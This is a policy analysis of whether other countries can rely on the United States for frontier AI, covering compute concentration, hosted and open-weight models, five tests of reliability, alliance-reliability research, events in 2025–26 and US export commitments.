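# Relying on the United States as a partner in responsible frontier AI development

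## What other countries depend on the United States for, and how to test its reliability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few American companies, mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build most of the strongest models, and American companies also own most of the hardware that runs them. A hospital in Portugal or a tax office in Kenya that uses these models therefore depends on the decisions of officials in Washington and executives at a few firms.

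Many governments see this dependence as a weakness. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes states that see overreliance on others for AI as a vulnerability and are looking with growing urgency for suppliers they can trust. The worry is sharpest among the middle powers, countries such as Japan, South Korea or France that have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. It extends to every partner, meaning any country that cooperates with the United States on AI, with or without a defence treaty. How well founded the worry is depends first on what these countries get from the United States.

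### The layers of AI supply

Other countries' dependence on the United States starts with chips. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text, code and images through specialised processors, which adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model to answer users' questions takes the same kind of processor. Nvidia, a Californian company, supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and the Chinese firm Huawei has a small but growing share. The American companies design their chips but don't manufacture them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

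Compute means AI chips and the data centres that house them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta rent capacity to customers over the internet, which is called cloud computing. Even leading AI developers rent compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

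The cloud companies also sell access to finished models. A European bank that buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, for example, depends on two American companies. Either could close the account, and the US government can give orders to both.

Cost is the main reason other countries have not built rivals to all this. American private investment in AI was almost $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives these figures and adds that the five big American firms may spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion more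 from private investors.

### How concentrated the supply is

The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It is based on customs records and domestic production figures. An older, more widely quoted Epoch AI estimate put the shares at three-quarters and 15%, based on the combined performance of known computing clusters as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares in that older estimate.

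The United States has a smaller lead in counts of notable new models. The Stanford survey and a tally from South Korea's science ministry, reported by Brookings, differ in their totals but rank countries in the same order.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
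| Performance of known AI clusters | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models released, Korean ministry's count | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | 2025 | Brookings |

The 72% is the share of compute located in the United States, while the 71% is the share the five firms own anywhere in the world. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt counts only towards the 71%, and a partner that hosts it has American-controlled compute on its own soil. American influence therefore extends beyond what either figure measures.

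China's share is the least certain entry. The Federal Reserve (2026) says to treat the Chinese numbers in its comparison as lower bounds, because little public information exists about China's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. A correction of that size would still leave China far behind. It would not help the countries in the "elsewhere" column, which also have difficulty maintaining their share because the amount of new AI computing power sold doubles every nine months, Epoch AI estimates. If a country buys the same quantity of chips each quarter, its share of new capacity halves in that time.

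China does not offer these countries an alternative source of chips either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

The American lead is much smaller in models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. (The index counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner, as both American and British.) The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Some scores make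 the gap look trivial. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the best American model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, found Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. By early December the gap had grown again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3's successor 11 to 12 points behind the best American models on Artificial Analysis's main index.

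The gap in months is more useful to a partner than the gap in percentages, because it shows roughly how far back the partner would fall if it lost American models and switched to the best Chinese ones. That would be between a few months and a year, which is a serious loss in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model, but hardly matters for drafting letters or summarising case files.

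### Why one kind of access can vanish and another cannot

Most people use frontier AI through hosted access, in which the model stays on servers run by its developer or a cloud company. The user's software sends a request over the internet with a digital key that identifies the account. The server checks the key, passes the request to the model and returns the answer. Anyone who controls the server can end access within minutes by cancelling a key, refusing requests from a given country or withdrawing the model altogether. In June 2026, a US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led the company to suspend both models for all users until the order was lifted.

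An open-weight model works differently, because its developer publishes the parameters as files. Anyone with enough compute can copy the files and run the model on their own machines, with no further contact with the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model released this way. The institute raises this as a danger, since users can also strip out the safeguards, and criminals can keep their copies too. That permanence also makes open-weight models attractive to a country worried about being cut off.

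The United States uses export controls to decide who may buy advanced chips. These are laws or orders that require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. A chip that has already arrived keeps working whatever Washington decides, but the next order may need a licence. A cutoff in chip supply therefore takes effect over months and years, as demand grows and old machines fall behind.

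Open-weight models are good enough to serve as a fallback. Since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. But a partner that adopts them takes on other dependencies. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among them, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The German broadcaster DW attributes this to American restrictions on advanced chips, which pushed Chinese firms to build dozens of open models on "good enough" technology. American companies also publish open-weight models, though these are usually weaker than their hosted ones. OpenAI released the downloadable gpt-oss-120b and the hosted GPT-5 two days apart in August 2025, and gpt-oss-120b scored about ten points lower on Epoch AI's index. A country can keep using a model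 it has downloaded, but no American or Chinese firm has to publish its next one.

Running the copy also takes chips, which are mostly American designs. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building Japanese models for robots and factories. It will be independent in models, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction over the chips. The French developer Mistral, Europe's best-known model company, also relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers.

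### Dependence in the other direction

American AI depends on foreign suppliers. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are the clearest example. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter still describes the global hardware supply chain as dependent on one Taiwanese foundry, even though TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Without it, an AI chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. Japan and Europe supply wafers, specialised materials, optics and measuring equipment.

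According to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, the United States has tripled its purchases of advanced AI-related products since 2023, and in the first two months of 2026 Taiwanese exports rose 62% from a year earlier and South Korean exports rose 105%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain and tracks advanced logic chips, memory and packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into one unit. Because supplies are tight, an American developer that lost Korean memory could not simply buy replacements elsewhere.

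This mutual need gives both sides a reason for restraint, but the dependence is unequal. If Washington orders a company to end hosted access, foreign users notice the same day. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, TSMC could keep printing chips with the machines it already has, and American developers would feel the shortage much later. Washington also has a legal advantage, because US Commerce Department rules reach some semiconductor equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The United States therefore claims a say over part of what its own suppliers sell. Only a few partners supply anything critical. Most countries, including Kenya and Portugal, have no equivalent of ASML, so for them the dependence runs one way. Even the Dutch and the Koreans, who do supply something critical, may not be able to turn that into bargaining power.

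### Relying on a state and trusting it

People often say they trust a country when they mean they can predict what it will do. Philosophers distinguish trust from prediction, and this affects what counts as evidence about the reliability of the United States.

In her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust", the New Zealand moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. We can rely on people without trusting them, as when we count on a colleague's fixed habits or an enemy's fear of punishment. She described trust as reliance on another's good will. It means leaving something we care about in someone else's hands, with some discretion over how to look after it, and expecting them not to use that discretion to do harm. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but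 not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

Russell Hardin, an American political theorist, gave a less sentimental account of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). He argued that you trust someone when you believe it is in their interest to take your interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, meaning that your interests become part of theirs. This requires more than interests that happen to match. Two drivers approaching each other both want to keep to their own side of the road, so each can count on the other to do so, but neither cares what happens to the other after they pass.

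Baier's account is awkward to apply to a state because governments change, officials disagree, and it is unclear whose good will would be in question. Hardin's account requires only interests, which states have, although he doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough about officials' motives to trust even their own government. A workable version for states borrows from both: to trust the United States is to expect its decisions to give weight to a partner's interests, whoever holds office, even when those interests conflict with American ones. That weight may come from friendship, from laws and treaties that oblige officials to consider the partner, or from concern for reputation. Segal, who directs digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the reputational risk in *The AI Balance of Power*. He warns that if US policymakers overstep or politicise their relations with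 AI firms, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt less of it.

American companies want foreign revenue, and that alone makes them likely to keep selling in ordinary times. A partner country can plan around this without assuming that anyone in Washington cares about that country. But years of normal service look the same whether they result from regard for the partner or from a temporary match of interests. Only occasions when the two sides' interests diverged can show which it was, so those occasions deserve far more weight than the uneventful years between them.

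### Five tests

Reliability is too broad to check against events, so this section divides it into five questions. The United States could pass any one of them while failing the others. The questions apply to American companies as well as to the government. Segal points out that AI firms could themselves cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A user who loses access may not much care whether a company or the government was responsible. The remedy differs, though, because a partner can sometimes switch companies but cannot replace the US government.

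The test of continuity is whether the United States keeps supplying a partner when stopping would serve American interests. Suppose a partner taxes American technology companies and a trade dispute follows. The United States passes if chip licences and model access continue undisturbed until the two sides settle. It fails if it cuts them off to get the tax repealed, or credibly threatens to, since a threat can force the partner to give in without an actual cutoff. Withdrawing a dangerously faulty model from everybody, Americans included, inconveniences the partner but is not evidence of how Washington ranks the partner's interests against its own.

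Notice means warning partners before a change and giving reasons. How much warning is enough depends on how long the user needs to adapt. A translation agency can switch models in an afternoon, while a health service that has built one into its patient records and checked its answers for clinical errors may need many months. The United States would pass this test if its Commerce Department told partner governments three months before changing a licence rule, named the models affected and the risk that prompted the change, and answered questions. It would fail if the health service's engineers learned of the change from error messages. Real emergencies leave no time for advance warning, but officials can still explain the change to the partner's government the same day, and refusing to do so would also be a failure.

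Even a well-explained decision can be wrong, and recourse means having some way to contest it. Suppose the United States mistakenly applies a rule against military users to a Norwegian university hospital. With recourse, the hospital or its government can appeal to a named office that applies a published standard, decides by a deadline and sometimes reverses itself. Without it, they can only lobby people with influence over the president. In 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed around earlier US export controls, and later dropped it. A reversal like that doesn't show that recourse exists, because the affected country may have had no way to bring it about.

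The fourth test is whether the United States shares test results, accident reports and warnings of new dangers with its partners in time for them to act. One case comes close to a pass. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, including its success at turning known software flaws into working exploits. This shows that the two governments' testers can work together and publish what they find, but Washington gave up little by publishing because the model was Chinese. Passing London or Tokyo an unflattering finding about an American model, before release and over the developer's objections, would be much stronger evidence. Failure here is also harder to see than a cutoff in service, because a ministry may never learn of a warning that nobody sent. This test therefore requires trust in Baier's sense more than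 continuity does.

Responsible conduct, the last of the five, means developing AI with care and in ways that benefit people outside the United States. American models affect a partner's citizens whether or not they use them. For example, if the developer of a new model that is very good at finding software weaknesses warns only American agencies and companies before release, the operators of a Polish power grid or a Brazilian bank will face the same attackers unprepared. To pass this test, the developer would give the people who maintain widely used software everywhere time to repair it, and would delay the release if they needed longer. The government's part is to require such care, or at least not to penalise it. This test also matters to countries with no American contracts, because attackers can use American models against them too.

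## Reading the wider record of American alliances

American companies have sold frontier AI abroad for only a few years, so Washington has had few occasions to pass or fail the five tests. Its record as a military ally is much longer. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, counts 19 American defence alliances with 71 countries between 1945 and 2003. Political scientists have spent more than four decades measuring how often states keep their alliance promises. This evidence is relevant to AI only to the extent that a state's conduct in one field predicts its conduct in another, which scholars still dispute.

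### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in a 1984 article that members of an alliance fear both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that an ally leaves, changes sides or fails to help when war comes. Entrapment means being dragged into a war over an ally's interests that one does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A country that fears abandonment may send troops to its ally's distant wars to prove its loyalty and so become entrapped, while one that stays out gives its ally less reason to come to its aid. Snyder expected the side that needs the alliance more to fear abandonment more.

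American allies commonly fear both abandonment and entrapment. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries and two quasi-allies and found that they feared one as much as the other. Most thought locally rather than globally, and they were least willing to take on the roles that Washington may most need them to play.

Partners have the same two worries about AI. Losing hosted access during a dispute is a kind of abandonment. The closest thing to entrapment is pressure to join American export controls against China at the expense of their own trade, as when Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales of lithography machines. Joining may please Washington, but it comes with no promise of continued access to models.

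### How often states keep alliance promises

Researchers usually start with a list of wars. For each war, they check whether any country in it had an alliance and whether the war met the conditions that trigger the treaty. They count each triggered treaty as a separate test case and mark the promise as honoured or violated according to what the ally then did.

The first studies of alliance reliability, by Alan Sabrosky and by Randolph Siverson and Joel King, measured only how often allies joined the war, and found rates of 27% and 23%. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many treaties promise much less than that. Some promise only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to a named enemy or region, so an ally can stay out of a war without breaking its treaty. After checking each case against the terms of the treaty, they found that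 allies had kept their promises 74.5% of the time. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) gives almost the same figure, about 75%, from new data.

The figure fell again in 2018, when Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the same approach to wars up to 2003 and found that allies had honoured 50% of commitments, and 41% of promises to defend an ally. The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), lies between the two.

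| Study | Wars covered | Promises honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all commitments | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts after 1945 | 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about two-thirds |

The 14% rate pulls the longer average down, but it is based on only 43 cases after 1945, so a single case moves it by more than two points. Storm points out that a newer edition of the war data counts New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War, which would turn one violation into a promise kept. The Arab League accounts for seven of the violations, including its members' failure to fight for Egypt in 1956 and for Iraq in 2003. Chiba and colleagues likewise attribute the low post-war figure for multilateral alliances to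 a few closely related cases.

A second problem is that the method covers only alliances that failed to prevent a war. Aggressors prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, so the firmest alliances rarely appear in the data. Wars between states also became rarer after 1945, while alliances multiplied. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the alliances in force before 1945 and only 19% of those in force afterwards.

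The American record shows how misleading the result can be. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain five cases since 1945 in which the United States owed an ally protection, all marked as violations. Two concern Taiwan, in 1954–55 and 1958. Two more come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when two treaties bound the United States to defend both sides. The fifth is Pakistan's 1971 war with India. None of the cases involves NATO. Its members have invoked Article 5, which treats an attack on one as an attack on all, only once, to help the United States after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data leave out attacks by non-state groups.

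Storm examines the 1958 case closely. On 23 August that year China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, small islands just off its coast that Taiwan's government held. Over six weeks China fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen and cut off its supplies for a time. The United States sent Taiwan howitzers and air-to-air missiles, and American ships escorted supply convoys. Taiwanese pilots used the missiles to win a series of air battles. The supply crisis ended in late September and China declared a ceasefire in October. This counts as a broken promise in the data because the coding rules require an ally to send at least 1,000 troops into the war or lose 100 people in battle. It looks more like a promise kept, though the treaty was so vague that it is hard to say what would have broken it. Each side had agreed to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

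Washington did worse in 1958 by another standard. It made plans for nuclear strikes on China and never told Taiwan, for fear of encouraging it to escalate. Taiwan received the help it needed without knowing of a plan that could have brought retaliation on its territory. Under the five tests, Washington would pass on continuity and fail on shared safety information.

Scholars also disagree about why states break their alliance promises. The 2003 article traces many broken promises to changes in a state's power or domestic politics after it signed. If so, partners should worry about how far American domestic politics has moved since the United States signed its main alliances in the 1940s and 1950s. *Why democracies aren't more reliable alliance partners*, a research summary from IGCC, a University of California institute, gives more weight to the strategic situation and to opportunities to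 renege. On this account, shared values and democratic institutions matter much less, so they offer less assurance to partners who count on them.

### Whether one broken promise spoils the others

Diplomats often assume that when a country breaks one promise, its other promises become less credible. If they are right, Japan should expect less from Washington on AI after Washington lets down Ukraine or Denmark.

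Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), disputed the assumption using crises before the First World War. He drew on the finding from social psychology that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. An opponent welcomes an adversary backing down, so it attributes this to circumstances rather than weakness. Mercer concluded that a reputation for firmness is not worth fighting for. Press, in *The Credibility of Power* (2004), came to a similar view from German decisions in the 1930s. German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

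Mercer's argument is less comforting to the United States than it first appears. By his reasoning, an ally that needed American help and did not get it will blame American character, because it did not want that outcome.

In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) argue that sceptics like Press have looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. Leaders in the middle of a crisis mostly discuss their opponent's strength and determination, but they formed their view of that determination earlier, partly from the opponent's past behaviour. Reputation should therefore affect which countries get challenged in the first place. Across a broad range of historical disputes, countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge as countries that stood firm or fought. The effect was strongest with the same opponent, but it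 extended to other countries and outlasted changes of leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite research in which states that honoured their alliances attracted more partners and got better terms. A 2020 review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes movement toward a consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions.

Partners also interpret the same event differently. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that allies who fear escalation more than abandonment may welcome American disloyalty to another ally. In survey experiments, for example, South Koreans who thought about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 became more confident of American protection once they recognised that the withdrawal could free resources for East Asia.

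Most of this research concerns resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war, and cutting a partner's access to a model carries no such risk. But its main lesson, that people reason from the past more readily when the new situation resembles the old one, still helps a partner decide which evidence to weigh. How the United States behaved over trade, technology and intelligence is better evidence of how it would behave over AI than its readiness to fight for Taiwan in 1958. The most useful cases are those in which Washington could withhold something quickly, with little loss to itself, and wanted something in return. Press ignores the record and looks at present interests and power, which also directs attention to how little Washington would lose by cutting off a particular partner.

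### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 3 March 2025, three days after quarrelling with President Zelensky on camera at the White House, President Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine. His CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed on 5 March that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence. A US agency also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that supplied satellite images from the American company Maxar. Washington restored aid and intelligence on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, so the pause broke no treaty promise of protection. It was still a clear failure of continuity, because Washington withheld supplies from a country at war to extract a concession. The loss of satellite images is also the closest precedent for hosted AI, because the US government cut off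 Ukraine's analysts from a commercial product by suspending their accounts, without anyone having to remove equipment from Ukraine.

Tariffs on allies followed on 2 April 2025, when Trump announced rates of 20% for the European Union, 24% for Japan and 25% for South Korea. A week later he suspended the higher rates for 90 days to allow negotiations. By the end of July all three had accepted 15% and promised large investments in the United States. Japan's and South Korea's defence treaties with the United States did not protect them from the tariffs, nor did the free trade agreement South Korea had had since 2012. Unlike in the Ukrainian case, the situation never returned to what it had been after the pressure eased.

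On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for these tariffs did not authorise them. American importers and a group of American states had brought the case, and the administration then turned to other tariff laws. Foreign governments benefited from a working American court system, but only after ten months and without any part in the proceedings. This recourse was slow, and partners cannot count on an American company having the same complaint as they do.

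Pressure on Denmark over Greenland went furthest, since it concerned an ally's territory. In January 2025, Trump refused to rule out using force to obtain the island. On 17 January 2026, he announced 10% tariffs on Denmark and seven other European NATO members that had taken its side, to last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. Four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs before anyone had paid them. The threat still counts against continuity because it was credible, and it targeted some of America's closest military partners for supporting another ally's borders.

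The changes inside NATO are less dramatic. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the members reaffirmed Article 5 and agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. Trump had demanded the 5%, but European governments also had their own reasons to accept it because they faced Russia. In Brussels on 18 June 2026, while the June 2026 suspension was in force, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rebuked the allies and began a six-month review of American forces in Europe. Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reports that he urged Europe to take the lead in its own defence. The review should end in December 2026, so allies do not yet know how it will affect them.

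Asian allies have had a different worry. In July 2026 the Chinese coast guard beat a Filipino serviceman with a baton at Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where the Philippines keeps troops on a grounded warship. The American ambassador condemned the attack and declared support for the Philippines. But Outside the Beltway's *Is America a Reliable Ally?* (2026), a blog post that quotes a New York Times report on the clash, describes growing doubt in Asia about what Washington would do while its war with Iran absorbed attention and weapons. James Joyner, who wrote the post, adds that China has been pushing in disputed waters for years under many American presidents, none of whom did much about it. This is a reason not to blame Trump for every disappointment.

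Payne (2026) also finds a long trend, writing in *A Fading Western Alliance System?* that the American consensus in favour of the alliances has been weakening since the Cold War ended, and that isolationist and internationalist ideas have competed in the United States for 250 years. Americans often complain that allies drag the country into wars. Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, rejects this complaint and blames American decisions at home for the country's military misadventures. Even if he is right, the complaint wins votes, and a future president could act on it.

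This administration treats alliances as exchanges more openly than its predecessors did. In July 2026 Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* described its limits on AI access as part of a broader transactional approach, in which shared values and security interests are no longer enough. Europeans joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, in the same summer that Washington restricted their access to the strongest models. Allies were already suspicious before the June suspension. In *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief published on 1 June, Scott and Pan (2026) reported fears abroad that Washington might use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. They advised the government to advertise American reliability instead of superiority, and to give allies better assurances that services would continue during a crisis.

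### What continued

The disputes have not ended the alliances. On 25 November 2026 Trump received Rutte at Mar-a-Lago for what NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) calls an "outstanding meeting". A week later the alliance's foreign ministers met in Brussels to discuss deterrence and support for Ukraine (NATO, 2026), and Rutte and US Secretary of State Rubio gave joint *Remarks* (2026) there. Friendly words are weak evidence, but regular meetings between senior officials keep channels open for handling future disputes.

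Troops are better evidence because they are expensive to keep and slow to move. Congress's December 2025 defence act prevents the Pentagon from holding forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless it first certifies that the reduction serves American interests. Congress can therefore slow a president's withdrawal of troops, but it cannot make a president defend an ally. Troop reductions are not a sure sign of abandonment. Storm notes that American forces in Europe once reached 193,000 soldiers and that the US Army had settled at around 60,000 there by the end of the last century. NATO survived and took in new members during that decline.

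Technical and intelligence ties also held. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few weeks after the suspension had cut off British users. Officials can evidently keep working together while their leaders quarrel, at least where both sides want the information.

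The case for American reliability rests on this continuity and on how quickly several of the worst episodes ended. The Ukrainian pause lasted days, and the Greenland tariffs never took effect. The case against it is that the reversals followed a concession or a negotiation, so Washington has learned that brief pressure on a dependent partner can work. Both arguments describe the events accurately, but the second should matter more to a partner that would have to give in within a day than to one that could endure a week's interruption.

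### What foreign publics think

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In the first four months of 2025, it asked about 28,000 adults in 24 countries and about 3,600 Americans how much they trusted various powers to regulate AI use effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Many of the interviews took place before the April tariffs.

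In November 2025 pollsters for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked people in 21 countries, ten of them in the EU, what the United States was to their country. Only 16% in the EU countries chose an ally that shares their interests and values, while 20% chose a rival or an adversary. The most common answer was a necessary partner with whom their country must cooperate. The think tank published the results in January 2026, but the interviews took place before the Greenland tariff threat.

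Opinion of this kind shifts a good deal with events and presidents. *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) uses Gallup interviews with 17,258 people in 24 countries, all conducted within 30 days of the fall of Kabul to the Taliban on 15 August 2021. Approval of the job performance of American leadership fell by seven points from the month before to the month after. The estimated fall was 4.7 points after adjustment for differences between countries, individual characteristics and existing trends. Approval of China and Russia did not rise in response. The drop was much smaller than the 12-point gain when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump earlier that year.

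The 12 points are a reason to read polls on American reliability with caution. These polls measure reactions to the president as much as judgements about the American state, and a partner planning a ten-year data centre needs the latter. Gallup also asks about job performance, and people can disapprove of a president while expecting every contract to be honoured. Pew asks about trust in Washington to regulate AI well, which doesn't show whether Washington will keep supplying it. Myrick and Marble say they cannot separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of the news coverage.

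Polls are more useful for predicting what foreign governments will find politically possible than for learning about export licences or what officials tell each other, since the public has no special knowledge of either. If most voters see the United States as a necessary partner but few see it as a friend, a minister can defend buying American models but will struggle to defend having no alternative.

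### What carries over to AI

The recent record is most relevant to AI where Washington used a partner's dependence as leverage. In the Ukrainian and tariff episodes, the United States had something the other side could not quickly replace and used it to press an unrelated or only partly related demand. Hosted AI creates the same kind of dependence, and nothing about a language model makes an administration less likely to bargain over access to it than over access to satellite images.

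Alliance compliance rates are a poor guide to the value of promised AI access. Much of the protection from a defence promise comes from deterrence. An attacker who thinks the United States might fight may stay away, so even an uncertain guarantee helps. Uncertain AI access has no such deterrent effect, and a hospital that expects its model to work three times out of four in a crisis still has to build a substitute. Countries also use AI every day but call on a defence promise perhaps once in a generation, so partners will learn about American conduct in AI much faster than they ever could about its conduct in NATO.

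AI access also has no equivalent of an alliance treaty. The missing legal wording matters less than one might expect, since neither Article 5 nor the American treaty with the Philippines explicitly requires a military response. Those treaties get their weight from the arrangements around them, such as American soldiers who would be in danger if war came, shared headquarters, and a Congress that writes troop levels into law. A president who wants to leave must dismantle these arrangements in public over months, while ending hosted access takes only an order and a few minutes of an engineer's time. The opportunities to renege, which the IGCC research treats as a main source of unreliability, are therefore far greater in AI.

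Private ownership also complicates the comparison, because defence promises come from a government alone, whereas AI access requires both the government and a company to be willing. Companies lose revenue when foreign customers leave, and they can lobby or sue in ways that foreign governments cannot, as importers did over the tariffs. But the Maxar case shows that this may help little in the first days, because a company under American law generally complies with the government before challenging it.

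The ways countries deal with allies they doubt may apply to AI better than the alliance promises themselves. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance negotiations, finds that states adjust how precise and institutionalised an agreement is according to how reliable they think the other side will be. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* describes another response, which is to ally with several states so that no single abandonment is fatal. Diversifying is harder in AI because the United States holds most of the compute and almost all the strongest models, so the precise terms of Washington's promises matter even more.

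## Checking what the United States has promised and what it can lawfully withdraw

Since July 2025 the United States has offered other countries access to its AI through a presidential order, a series of bilateral deals and three multilateral declarations. None of these is a treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and becomes part of American law, whereas a political declaration commits a government only as far as it cares about its reputation. Governments usually write "shall" when they mean to bind themselves and "intend" or "endeavor" when they want to keep their options open. The powers to cut off access are much firmer because they come from a statute with criminal penalties.

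### The export programme and the bilateral deals

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. The plan proposed exporting American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In return, the administration expected allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell China what American firms cannot. It proposed using tariffs and export rules that reach foreign-made goods against allies that made such sales.

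Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed the same day, turned the offer into a programme. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and told other agencies to help finance the chosen ones. The packages must still comply with export controls. The order binds American agencies but gives foreign buyers no rights, because, like almost all executive orders, it has a clause ruling out enforcement in court. A later president could revoke it with a new order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

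The programme has since grown. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages, along with a new Treasury fund at the World Bank and loans from several American agencies. Financing makes the offer firmer than a statement of goodwill, since an American lender loses money if Washington later cuts off the project's supply of chips. But a contract that obliges an agency to lend does not oblige the Commerce Department to license exports.

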